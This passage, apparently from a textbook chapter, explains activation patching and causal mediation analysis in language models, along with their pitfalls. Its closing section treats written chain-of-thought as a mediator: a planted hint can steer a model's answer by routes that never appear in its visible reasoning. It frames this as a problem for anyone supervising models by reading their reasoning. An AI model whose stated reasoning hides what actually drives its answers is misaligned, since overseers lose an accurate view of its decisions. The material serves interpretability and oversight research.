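The company in the routing example had only a log, so it had to argue for its assumptions. A researcher with a model's weights can run the experiment instead.

Mediation analysis of a frozen language model needs none of the untestable assumptions it requires in people. The model's computation graph is its complete causal graph, because every activation is a fixed function of the prompt and the weights. Earlier components affect both an attention head and the output, but they don't confound the head's effect, because the experimenter overwrites its activation directly. This cuts the arrows into the head, as the do-operator requires.

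Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues note in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) that an experimenter can run the same sentence through the same model under any number of interventions, and so can compute even Y(1, M(0)) directly. The only remaining statistical step is averaging over prompts, and the average applies only to prompts like those tested.

### The procedure

*Activation patching* replaces an internal value computed on one input with the value computed on another, and measures how the output changes. Take the clean prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model completes with "Paris", and the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

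1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run. Everything after that component computes from the new value.

If the third run moves the answer towards "Paris", the component carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. The experimenter then repeats this run for every component of interest. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, so testing each one takes 144 patched runs per pair of prompts.

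The usual outcome is a *logit difference*. A logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Here the difference is LD = logit(Paris) − logit(Rome), and Zhang and Nanda scale the patch's effect by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

```
effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)
```

Suppose LD is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted one and −1 in the patched run. The effect is then 3/8, meaning the patch restored 37.5% of the difference. An effect of 0 means the patch left LD at its corrupted value, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value.

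The logit difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so a component that raises the logits of all city names equally leaves it unchanged. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends the logit difference because it controls for such effects, and warns that raw probability can miss components that suppress the right answer. If "Paris" has a probability of 1% in the corrupted run, a component that suppresses "Paris" can lower that probability by at most one percentage point, whereas the logit has no lower bound.

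The treatment in this experiment is whatever differs between the prompts, so the choice of prompts determines which components patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find components that represent which leader is named, but not components that represent that the answer should be a country, because that is true of both prompts. Swapping "The Colosseum is in" for its Italian translation would instead find components that track the language.

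*Ablation* needs only one prompt, because it overwrites an activation with zeros or with its average over many texts. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer pairs of prompts, because zero has no special meaning for most activations and ablation tends to push the model further from the states it reaches on ordinary text.

### Noising and denoising

The runs described above copy clean activations into a corrupted run, which researchers call *denoising*. *Noising* goes the other way, copying a corrupted activation into a clean run. If we count the clean prompt as the treatment, the two procedures measure different effects:

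| | Denoising | Noising |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt the model runs on | Corrupted | Clean |
| Source of the patched activation | Clean run | Corrupted run |
| What the experimenter looks for | Patches that restore the behaviour | Patches that break it |
| Effect measured | PIE: Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | NIE: Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) |

The patched run in noising also gives the natural direct effect when compared with the corrupted run instead of the clean one.

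Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to show how much the results of denoising and noising can differ. In the first, component C produces the right answer only if A and B both supply the right signal. Denoising A alone does nothing, because B is still corrupted, while noising A alone breaks the behaviour. In the second, C needs the right signal from only one of them. Denoising A restores the behaviour, while noising A does nothing, because B still works. An experimenter who ran only one procedure could wrongly conclude that A plays no part. The difference between the two results is the interaction effect.

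A successful denoising patch late in the network can restore the behaviour without showing which earlier components produced the patched activation. In one example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Noising shows that both are necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its clean activation already reflects the information the head copied.

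Some datasets already contain suitable pairs. *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for studying reward models, which score answers, often to train other models. It treats the answer people preferred as clean and the one they rejected as corrupted, and it uses noising by default.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

In 2020, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues brought mediation analysis to language models in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*. The treatment was a one-word change to a sentence, and the mediators were neurons and attention heads. The outcome was the probability of the pronoun that goes against a stereotype, divided by the probability of the one that fits it.

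After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The study defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, which is about 93.

The researchers tested five versions of GPT-2, with 82 million to 1.56 billion parameters. One dataset combined 17 sentence templates with 169 occupations, giving 2,873 examples. The other two, Winobias and Winogender, contain sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". In this example, the treatment replaced "she" with "he", and the outcome compared the continuations "was screaming" and "was caring".

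On the occupations, the average total effect ranged from 97 to 225 across the five models. It was 0.12 in a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights, so the bias came from training. On Winobias, the effect mostly grew with model size, from 0.12 to 1.05. Averaging these ratios can hide large differences between groups of jobs. GPT-2 small's average of 112 on the occupations combined 129 for stereotypically female jobs with 15 for stereotypically male ones.

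To measure the indirect effect, Vig and colleagues kept "nurse" in the prompt and gave the mediator the value it would have had with "man". The resulting effect is the PIE, which they call by Pearl's name, the natural indirect effect.

The effect was concentrated in a small share of the heads and neurons. In GPT-2 small on Winobias, patching 10 heads matched the effect of patching all 144, and the first six heads the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. On the occupations, patching 4% of the neurons matched the effect of patching all of them, and most of these neurons were in the word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer) or in the first layer. The random model showed no such concentration in its heads.

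Many of the other 134 heads reduced the bias, and a search for the largest contributions leaves those out. A small set can therefore match the total even though components outside it also matter.

The longer version of the study also compared the effect of patching components together with the sum of their individual effects. For attention heads, the two differed by at most about 11%. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the individual effects added up to 4.0, while patching all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Ranking neurons one at a time thus missed nearly all of their joint effect. The results for heads also held in two other models that predict text from left to right, but were mixed for models such as BERT, which fill in missing words.

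### Tracing facts and finding a circuit

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) helped make patching a standard tool. Kevin Meng and colleagues wanted to find where a model retrieves a fact, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. They used a form of denoising called *causal tracing*. They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Eiffel Tower"), then restored clean activations at chosen layers and positions to see which of them brought the answer back. For MLP blocks, the effect was strongest in early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject. The researchers concluded that these blocks retrieve the fact while the model processes its subject.

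Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL, the largest version, with 145 pairs of prompts, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. Random noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but replacing the subject with a similar one did not. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text doesn't produce, which disrupts more than its knowledge of the subject. They do not dismiss the original finding, and swapping tokens gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks. The evidence that facts are stored in a narrow band of layers therefore depends partly on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt.

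Kevin Wang and colleagues studied a grammatical task in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023). Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", GPT-2 small should answer "Mary", the indirect object. The team looked for a *circuit*, a set of components that together perform the task, and found one made of attention heads with different roles. These are its main groups, with the number of heads that Zhang and Nanda count in each:

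| Head group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 2 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal that the name is repeated |
| Induction heads | 2 | Detect the same repetition by a different route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry that signal to the last position and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | At the last position, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
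| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |

On 500 such prompts, Zhang and Nanda found that the name movers put 58% of their attention on the indirect object, on average.

Wang's team used *path patching* to work out how the groups connect. In this method, a patch reaches only one chosen later component, and everything else keeps its original input. This can distinguish two cases that look the same under ordinary patching. Head A may affect the output only through head B, or it may affect the output directly while B takes input from A and adjusts the strength of the result.

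Patching one head at a time is not enough to recover the circuit. When Zhang and Nanda tried it with token swaps and logit differences, every head they detected was in the published circuit, but they missed one of the four S-inhibition heads and two of the three name movers. They concluded that finding the rest had required both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

Wang's team found the *backup name movers* through ablation. When they disabled the name movers, the model could still do much of the task because other heads that normally contribute little began copying the right name. Disabling a name mover therefore makes it look less important than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a later study in which backups replaced about 70% of the disabled component's contribution, so an experimenter would measure only the remaining 30%.

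### Choosing a mediator

Both GPT-2 studies used parts of the model's architecture, which may not be the best units for an explanation. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024; published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2026) organises research on model internals by the kind of mediator each study uses and how it searches for the relevant ones.

| Mediator | Advantages | Drawbacks |
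|---|---|---|
| Whole layer, or one of its blocks | There are few, so even slow methods can test them all | Each holds many kinds of information, so a large effect explains little |
| Neuron | Precise, and easy to test one by one | Often responds to several unrelated things |
| Set of neurons | Can capture joint effects | n neurons form 2ⁿ possible sets |
| Attention head | Far fewer than neurons, and shows how information moves between tokens | Usually has several roles, and other heads may compensate for its loss |
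| Direction or subspace | Can represent a concept spread across many neurons | There are infinitely many, so finding the right one takes training |
| Learned feature | Often easy to interpret, and needs no prior hypothesis | May not be something the model itself uses |

A *direction* is a weighted combination of neuron activations, such as 0.6 times one activation plus 0.8 times another. Directions matter because a model can represent far more concepts than it has neurons, provided only a few concepts are active at once. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts, which is why so many neurons respond to unrelated things.

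Learned features are directions found by a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large set of features, using only a few for any given input. The reconstruction is imperfect, and nobody has a list of the model's true features to compare it with. A person or another language model must also interpret each feature. Mueller and colleagues report one comparison in which disabling such features was significantly more effective than disabling neurons. They add that some concepts don't fit on a single direction. For example, some models represent the days of the week as points around a circle.

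### Searching for the relevant ones

When the candidates form a finite list, an experimenter can patch each one and rank them by effect. This requires no hypothesis about how the model works, but the number of runs grows with the number of components, and each run takes more compute in a larger model. *Attribution patching* takes less compute because it estimates the effects of all the patches from a small, fixed number of passes through the network. It uses the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each activation. Mueller and colleagues do not count attribution patching as a causal method, because it never actually replaces the activations and its estimates can be wrong.

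There are too many sets of components to test them all, so Vig and colleagues used two shortcuts. One takes the components with the largest individual effects. The other is *greedy*, and at each step adds whichever component most increases the joint effect.

Researchers find candidate directions and subspaces by optimisation rather than by working through a list. A *probe* is a classifier trained to predict some concept, such as whether a noun is plural, from the model's activations. It finds directions that correlate with the concept, but the model may not use them, so the experimenter still has to patch them. *Distributed alignment search* includes the intervention in the search. The researcher proposes a causal graph for the task, then uses training to find a subspace that behaves like one of the graph's variables when the subspace's values are swapped between inputs. The method can test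 a hypothesis about the model, but the researcher has to come up with the hypothesis first.

Mueller and colleagues say the choice of mediator depends on the purpose of the study. Patching every attention head or layer may be enough to locate a behaviour. Searching for a subspace suits a researcher who already has a specific hypothesis. Learned features are a strong starting point for someone who has no hypothesis but plenty of computing power.

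### A test with planted mediators

These methods are hard to check because nobody knows for certain which components of a real model they should find. Asiaee (2026), in *Specialist Mediators*, therefore built small models in which the right components were known. The aim was to find the components that carry what a model gains from fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular kind of data. The treatment was the fine-tuning, so Asiaee copied activations from the fine-tuned model into the original model and kept the prompt the same.

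The main test used a transformer with 16 attention heads, of which Asiaee fine-tuned only three. Each method then picked three heads. Its score was the number of heads in both the picked and fine-tuned sets, divided by the number in at least one of them. A method that picked two of the three fine-tuned heads would score 0.5, because the two sets would contain four different heads.

A simple alternative to patching is to choose the heads whose activations changed most. In the basic version of the test, this method scored a perfect 1.00 and greedy patching scored 0.90. The scores were the same after Asiaee added noise to the other heads. In the third version, Asiaee copied the planted heads into three decoys and scaled the decoys' outputs down to 5%, so their activations changed a great deal but hardly affected the answer. Greedy patching then scored 0.80, and choosing heads by activation change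 scored 0.48.

The gap between patching and activation size arises because activation size measures only the link from treatment to mediator, while patching also measures the link from mediator to outcome. With five training runs and standard errors of 0.12 and 0.15, the gap is not conclusive on its own. The result was clearer in a simpler linear model, where greedy patching scored 1.00 and activation size scored 0.39. The patching method also mattered, since ranking the transformer's heads by their individual effects scored only 0.64.

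Asiaee also fine-tuned Pythia-410M, a small open language model, on three sets of questions and tested 408 heads and MLP blocks. The outcome was the log-probability of the correct answer followed by an end-of-text marker. Patching the five highest-ranked components recovered 93% of the improvement on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and all of it on a set of biomedical questions, but only 34% on school mathematics problems.

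Those high figures are weak evidence of where the model stores knowledge. On MMLU, 89% of the improvement came from the end marker, so the model had mostly learned to stop after its answer, and its accuracy stayed near the level of guessing. On the biomedical questions, about 62% of the improvement came from the marker. The patches located what fine-tuning had changed, but much of that change was to when the model stopped writing.

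## Where activation patching misleads

Patching one activation in a frozen model measures exactly how the output changes when that activation changes and the rest of the model runs on the original input. Researchers usually use the result to rank components, assemble circuits and describe what a head does. These uses assume that the effect stays roughly the same when other parts of the model change too, but often it doesn't.

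### The interaction inside a patch

Attention heads and MLPs add their outputs to the residual stream rather than replacing what is already there. Suppose a head M outputs h, and r is everything else in the stream at that point, including the total from earlier layers and the outputs of the other heads in M's layer. Later layers receive only the sum, r + h. So r is a *bypass*, a route by which information from the prompt gets past the head. The architecture gives every head and MLP a bypass, whatever the model has learned.

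The experimenter can take h from the clean or the corrupted prompt, and r likewise, which gives four forward passes (complete runs of the model):

| | Head's output from the clean prompt | Head's output from the corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass from the clean prompt | Y(1, M(1)), the ordinary clean run | Y(1, M(0)), the noising run |
| Bypass from the corrupted prompt | Y(0, M(1)), the denoising run | Y(0, M(0)), the ordinary corrupted run |

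Noising compares the two cells in the top row, which gives the NIE, and denoising compares the two in the bottom row, which gives the PIE. The interaction effect is the difference between those comparisons:

```
INT = NIE − PIE
    = [Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))] − [Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]
```

So NIE = PIE + INT, which is only arithmetic. What matters is how large INT gets, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a formula for it:

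```
INT = δMᵀ H̄ δB
```

Here δM is the change in the head's output when the prompt changes, δB is the corresponding change in the bypass, and H̄ is the average curvature of the later layers' response. INT is zero if changing the prompt doesn't affect the head's output or doesn't affect the bypass, or if the later layers respond linearly. Attention, normalisation and MLPs are all nonlinear, so INT can be large when the two prompts differ a lot.

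### Head L9H9

L9H9, which is head 9 in layer 9, is one of the three name movers in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each corrupted prompt used three different names, so that no name repeated. These are some of the results, in units of logit difference, with each head's rank among all 144:

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
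|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L9H0 | Backup name mover | +0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |

Restoring L9H9 in the corrupted run helps more than restoring any other head. Removing it from the clean run lowers performance by only 0.294, because the interaction cancels nearly all of its effect. For L9H6, the interaction more than cancels the effect, so someone who ran only the noising experiment would conclude that the model does better without that head.

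Part of the reason is that other heads behave differently once the name movers are gone. When the researchers ablated all three name movers, the backup head L11H2 went from hurting performance (−0.36) to helping (+0.24), and a negative name mover went from −1.25 to +0.27. But a negative INT doesn't prove that a head has a backup or is one. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers all have negative INT, yet three of them had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working.

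### Why ranking by PIE fails too

Subtracting INT and ranking heads by PIE, which measures only what passes through the head itself, can also mislead, because it misses heads that belong to the circuit. Nine heads in the circuit detect the repeated name or pass that information on. The corrupted prompt has no repeated name, so the heads that normally use the signal from these nine are not doing so, and restoring one of the nine has almost no effect. The published circuit has 26 heads. All nine rank in the top 26 under noising, but only L5H5 does under denoising, in 19th place.

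Agreement between the two rankings depends mostly on how similar the prompts are. For subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one noun is singular or plural, the rank correlation between NIE and PIE in GPT-2 small is 0.996. It is 0.603 for gender bias and 0.509 for indirect objects with three new names. For that last task, the correlation falls to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium, so a head's rank on one measure is a poor predictor of its rank on the other.

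Using more similar prompts doesn't solve the problem. If the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, the correlation between the two rankings for indirect objects in GPT-2 small rises to 0.919. But a name still repeats in both prompts, and noising then leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26. The correlation is high partly because neither ranking detects those heads.

Checks on toy models can also miss the issue. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from short programs, because they know the correct circuit in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction in 99 of 129 such models.

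### Sets of heads

Effects measured one component at a time do not sum to the components' joint effect. In a GPT-2 small task that requires completing a year with a later one, ablating one early MLP lowers the outcome by 0.374 and ablating the next lowers it by 0.517. Ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, because each MLP partly compensates when only the other is ablated.

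For indirect objects, ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads explain the gap. Removing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated, because they then push the model towards the wrong name. The interaction between the two groups is therefore −1.08 − 1.44 = −2.52, and adding it to the two separate effects gives the total to within rounding (4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 = 3.67). The same thing happened on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so it is not an artefact of averaging.

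The standard test of a circuit is to ablate everything outside it. This measures how the outside heads behave while the circuit works, but they can behave in the opposite way when it doesn't.

### What patching one site at a time cannot distinguish

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, ask which explanations an experiment could tell apart, given only the internal states it reaches. Suppose component A feeds component B, and summarise their outputs by two numbers, a and b. On the clean prompt both are 0, and B always recomputes to b = 2a. Consider two hypotheses about the output:

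```
Hypothesis 1:  a + b
Hypothesis 2:  a + b + a(b − 2a)
```

If we patch A to 1, B recomputes to 2 and both hypotheses predict 3. If we patch B to 1 while A stays at 0, both hypotheses predict 1. In general, patching A alone only reaches points on the line b = 2a, and patching B alone only reaches points on the line a = 0. The extra term in hypothesis 2 is zero on both lines, so single-site patching cannot distinguish the two hypotheses. Patching both sites to 1 can, because hypothesis 1 then predicts 2 and hypothesis 2 predicts 1.

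A cubic polynomial in two variables, one for each site, has 10 coefficients. Patching one site while the other stays clean measures the polynomial along a line, where four numbers determine it. The two lines cross at the clean state, so they share one of those numbers. Single-site patching therefore determines 7 of the 10 dimensions and misses 3, or 30%. With five sites, it determines 16 of 56 dimensions and misses 71.4%.

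These percentages hold for idealised connections that follow a straight line. Only terms of degree five or higher can go undetected through a normalisation step, and no polynomial term can go undetected through a softmax (the function attention uses to weight tokens). In real models, the recomputed states scatter around any line fitted to them. Across 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, single-site patching was never completely insensitive to any cubic hypothesis.

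Patching one site at a time would often have nearly missed an interaction between the two sites. In 171 of the 185 runs, the interaction predicted from the connection between the sites was over ten times larger, in mean square, on states reached by patching both sites than on states reached by patching one. Kadu and colleagues chose this analysis after inspecting the data, and many runs shared prompts. The count also measures only how visible such an interaction would be if it existed, not whether the models contain one.

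### A reassuring test

One can find out by running the missing combinations. Kadu and colleagues did this for S-inhibition heads and the name movers they influence. They changed a name mover's output twice, once with the S-inhibition head at its clean value and once with that head altered, and compared the two effects. The calculation has the same form as INT, but only one upstream head changes, instead of the whole prompt.

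In the median run, the name mover's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size, or about 0.007 logits. The effect could change more in single states, and the largest change within a run was typically 17.4%. In a preregistered replication on 24 new prompts, the change stayed within both preregistered limits in all eight sentence templates. The comparison with heads that have no known role in the task was inconclusive because most of the control measurements were too close to numerical noise.

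This doesn't contradict the large interaction at L9H9, where everything in the bypass switched to another prompt at once. In this experiment, one head changed and the experimenters forced the name mover's output. Forcing the output excludes any effect from changing where the name mover attends, which is how S-inhibition heads are thought to work. So there is decent evidence that a name mover's measured effect persists when one such head changes, but not that it persists when the prompt changes.

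### The ablation method and the sample

Researchers usually report a circuit's *faithfulness*, the share of the model's logit difference that remains after they ablate everything outside the circuit. Kevin Wang's team reported 87% for the indirect-object circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with small changes. They varied whether they ablated whole components or the *edges* between them, whether they substituted average activations or activations from another prompt, and whether they ablated at all token positions or only at those outside the circuit's description. Depending on the combination, faithfulness went above 100% or below 0%. Ablating edges at specific positions matches the circuit's description best, and it gave a median score well over 100%, which means the circuit alone favoured the right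 name more strongly than the full model did.

Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher scores than dividing one average by another. Scores on individual prompts also varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can match the model on average while failing on many of the prompts.

Some of this sensitivity is legitimate, since different ablations measure different things. Miller and colleagues give a compiled toy model in which one edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The edge belongs to the circuit if it is ablated with zeros, which destroy that information, but not if it is ablated with its value from another prompt, which changes nothing. Three automatic circuit-finding methods had seemed to fail on such models, but all three recovered the circuit perfectly once the researchers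 compared their results with the correct circuit for the type of ablation each method used.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how edge effects and circuits vary with the prompts used. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of an edge typically had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. With a common gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. They also resampled the dataset 100 times, drawing with replacement from the original prompts, and searched for a circuit each time. The average overlap between two circuits (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) was 0.561 across three models and three tasks. Paraphrased prompts gave more stable circuits, with an overlap of 0.799.

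The choice of settings made a bigger difference. For the task about years, in a Llama model with about a billion parameters, one configuration found a circuit of 28 edges and another a circuit of 10. Each disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs, yet their overlap was 0.086, or three shared edges. Low overlaps on the indirect-object task matter less because the same model's circuits worked poorly there, disagreeing with it on roughly 70% of inputs or more. All these circuits came from approximations, so circuits found by exact patching could be more stable.

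### Subspaces and dormant pathways

Patching a direction instead of a whole component can mislead in a different way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how such a patch can change the output through a pathway that the model wasn't using.

Take two directions inside an MLP. The first differs between the prompts, with a value of 4 for the Eiffel Tower and 0 for the Colosseum, but the MLP's output weights ignore it. It is *disconnected*. The second would push the answer towards "Paris" if it became active, but it has the same value on both prompts. It is *dormant*. Neither explains how the model tells the two landmarks apart. Now patch along the direction halfway between them, from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt:

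```
v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

change = (4/√2) v = 2 v_disconnected + 2 v_dormant
```

The difference between the two runs in the disconnected direction sets the size of the patch, and half of that difference is added to the dormant direction. The model therefore answers "Paris", and the experimenter concludes that v represents the landmark. Patching the whole MLP would not have this effect, because the dormant value is the same in both runs.

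Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find such a direction in GPT-2 small. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that in their experiments, patching this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the entire MLP that contains it increased the difference by 8%.

Another description of the same facts is that two real pathways normally cancel out and the patch disturbs only one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, because it would have to be true of nearly every MLP that sits between two communicating components. They also found a direction in the residual stream whose role held up when they traced it by other means. According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, patching that direction also has a larger effect than patching the whole state at its site. A larger effect from patching a direction than from patching the whole state is therefore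 a reason to suspect the result, but it doesn't prove that the result is misleading.

More generally, a patch may put the model into a state it never reaches by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, compared natural activations with those produced by three popular methods: shifting along an average difference, sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search. With all three, the patched activations were further from natural ones than two sets of natural activations are from each other. Some departures are harmless because nothing downstream responds to them. Others activate hidden pathways, and checking the patch's size won't necessarily catch them, since the change along v is never larger than the natural difference between the two prompts.

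A related problem affects *steering vectors*, directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its text, for example to make it more polite or formal. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, tested two models on five traits and found that geometrically different vectors produced equivalent behaviour. The steering worked reliably, but that doesn't establish which direction, if any, the model uses to represent the trait.

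### Many circuits for one behaviour

These cases raise the possibility that a behaviour has no single correct explanation, at least by researchers' current standards. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using a network small enough to check every circuit. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

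They found 85 different circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates, or about 45,500 in all. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms passed the standard causal test perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements.

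Widening a toy network's layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left fewer neurons idle, but the decline stopped at around four tasks. A language model does far more with its neurons than a toy network does, so the problem may be smaller there, but nobody has shown that it is. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

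### Finding a fact and editing it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that causal tracing, which is meant to find where a model stores a fact, gave no insight into which MLP layer to edit when replacing one fact with another. Edits could succeed in layers where tracing had not located the fact. The researchers also tried variants of the task, including erasing a fact and amplifying it. In one variant, tracing results were somewhat related to editing success, but which layer was edited predicted success far better.

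Makelov and colleagues show that patching along a single direction is approximately equivalent to the kind of small weight change that fact-editing methods make. An edit can therefore work by activating a previously dormant pathway, whether or not the edited weights stored the fact.

This undermines the inference that a fact was in layer 17 because editing that layer changed it. It doesn't show that tracing is wrong about where information flows in the unedited model.

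### Do claims outrun their evidence?

Joshi and colleagues argue that such failures have a common form, in which a paper claims more than its experiment supports. If patching a set of components restores a behaviour, that shows the patch is sufficient, on average, for the prompts tested. Calling those components "the mechanism" also implies that the behaviour needs them and that no other set would produce it. Likewise, a vector that makes a model refuse requests is a way to control refusal, but its effect doesn't establish that the model itself computes with a refusal variable.

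Their remedy is to state what is being estimated, which interventions are allowed, and which rival explanations those interventions cannot distinguish. The list of rivals is the most important of these because researchers can use it to predict where a finding may fail. For example, if sentiment and topic always changed together in the data, a direction found there may mix the two, so it is likely to be unreliable on text where they vary independently.

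Their survey judged 53.5% of published claims to be worded too strongly, but this is suggestive at best. The figure falls to 47.0% if phrases like "the circuit" count as mere names. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the original annotations under human oversight. When seven models repeated the classification, their figures ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%, and agreement about the strength of the claims fell short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. The argument doesn't depend on the survey, though, because the XOR network and the dormant direction support it without any judgement about wording.

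Pragmatists reply that a method can be useful without identifying a mechanism. According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should judge interpretability by results on well-chosen practical tasks. Wu and colleagues, who used distributed alignment search, similarly replied to Makelov and colleagues that an explanation has met its goals if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. The editing results give this view some support, since the edits worked even when the account of where the fact was stored failed.

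Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a practical task is informative only if it carries over to the situation one cares about, because a method can work for a reason that stops applying. They cite edits that revert when someone paraphrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of text.

Both sides are right about different uses. An engineer who can test a steering vector on the inputs it will be used on has little need to know what the vector represents. A safety argument usually concerns inputs that nobody has tried, such as a new way of tricking the model into complying. Past success is weak evidence about those inputs unless something explains why it should continue. Identification results also hold only under assumptions about the data, which someone still has to check.

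### What to report

A study should run both noising and denoising, because NIE and PIE can rank the same heads very differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues advise treating the difference between them as a finding in its own right. A large INT is a sign that the effect depends on context and that a ranking may have missed something. Anyone who wants to reuse a head's effect after changing another head should run all four combinations, as Kadu and colleagues did. They also recommend recording the internal states that each experiment reaches and using the same range of patch strengths when comparing designs. In their data, 105 of 185 runs seemed to show a weakness of joint patching, and matching the ranges cut that to 9.

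Miller and colleagues ask that circuit studies describe the ablation exactly and report results on the worst prompts as well as the average. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard suggest redrawing the dataset at least 100 times and calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 0.8. They describe this threshold as tentative, and their own average of 0.561 falls below it. They also recommend varying the settings and the strength of the corruption. For a subspace, Makelov and colleagues want evidence beyond the effect on the output, such as tracing which components write to the direction and which read from it.

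Joshi and colleagues add a checklist that ends with the alternative explanations an experiment has not ruled out and the conditions to which its result applies. A report on head L9H9 might state that in GPT-2 small, on 1,000 indirect-object prompts paired with versions containing three different names, restoring the head raised the logit difference by 2.575 (95% interval ±0.073) and removing it lowered the difference by 0.294 (±0.037). It might also note that other heads change their behaviour when the name movers are missing, and that readers should not expect either number to hold for other kinds of prompt.

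## Written reasoning as a mediator

Experimenters can patch text as well as activations. When a model writes a chain of thought before it answers, that text lies between the prompt and the answer, as an attention head does, but people can read it and edit it. Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with the hint "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". The hint is the treatment, the chain of thought is the mediator, and the probability of answering B is the outcome:

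```
hint → chain of thought → answer
hint ───────────────────→ answer
```

The lower arrow exists because the prompt is still part of the model's input when it answers, so the hint can change the answer through computation that does not appear in the text. How much of the hint's effect takes each route matters to anyone who hopes to supervise a model by reading its reasoning.

### Crossing hints with reasoning

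To measure the split, the experimenter has the model write one chain of thought with the hint in its prompt and one without. The experimenter then pairs each text with each prompt and records the probability of B. With made-up numbers, the results might be:

| | Reasoning written with the hint | Reasoning written without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the hint | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Prompt without the hint | 0.45 | 0.10 |

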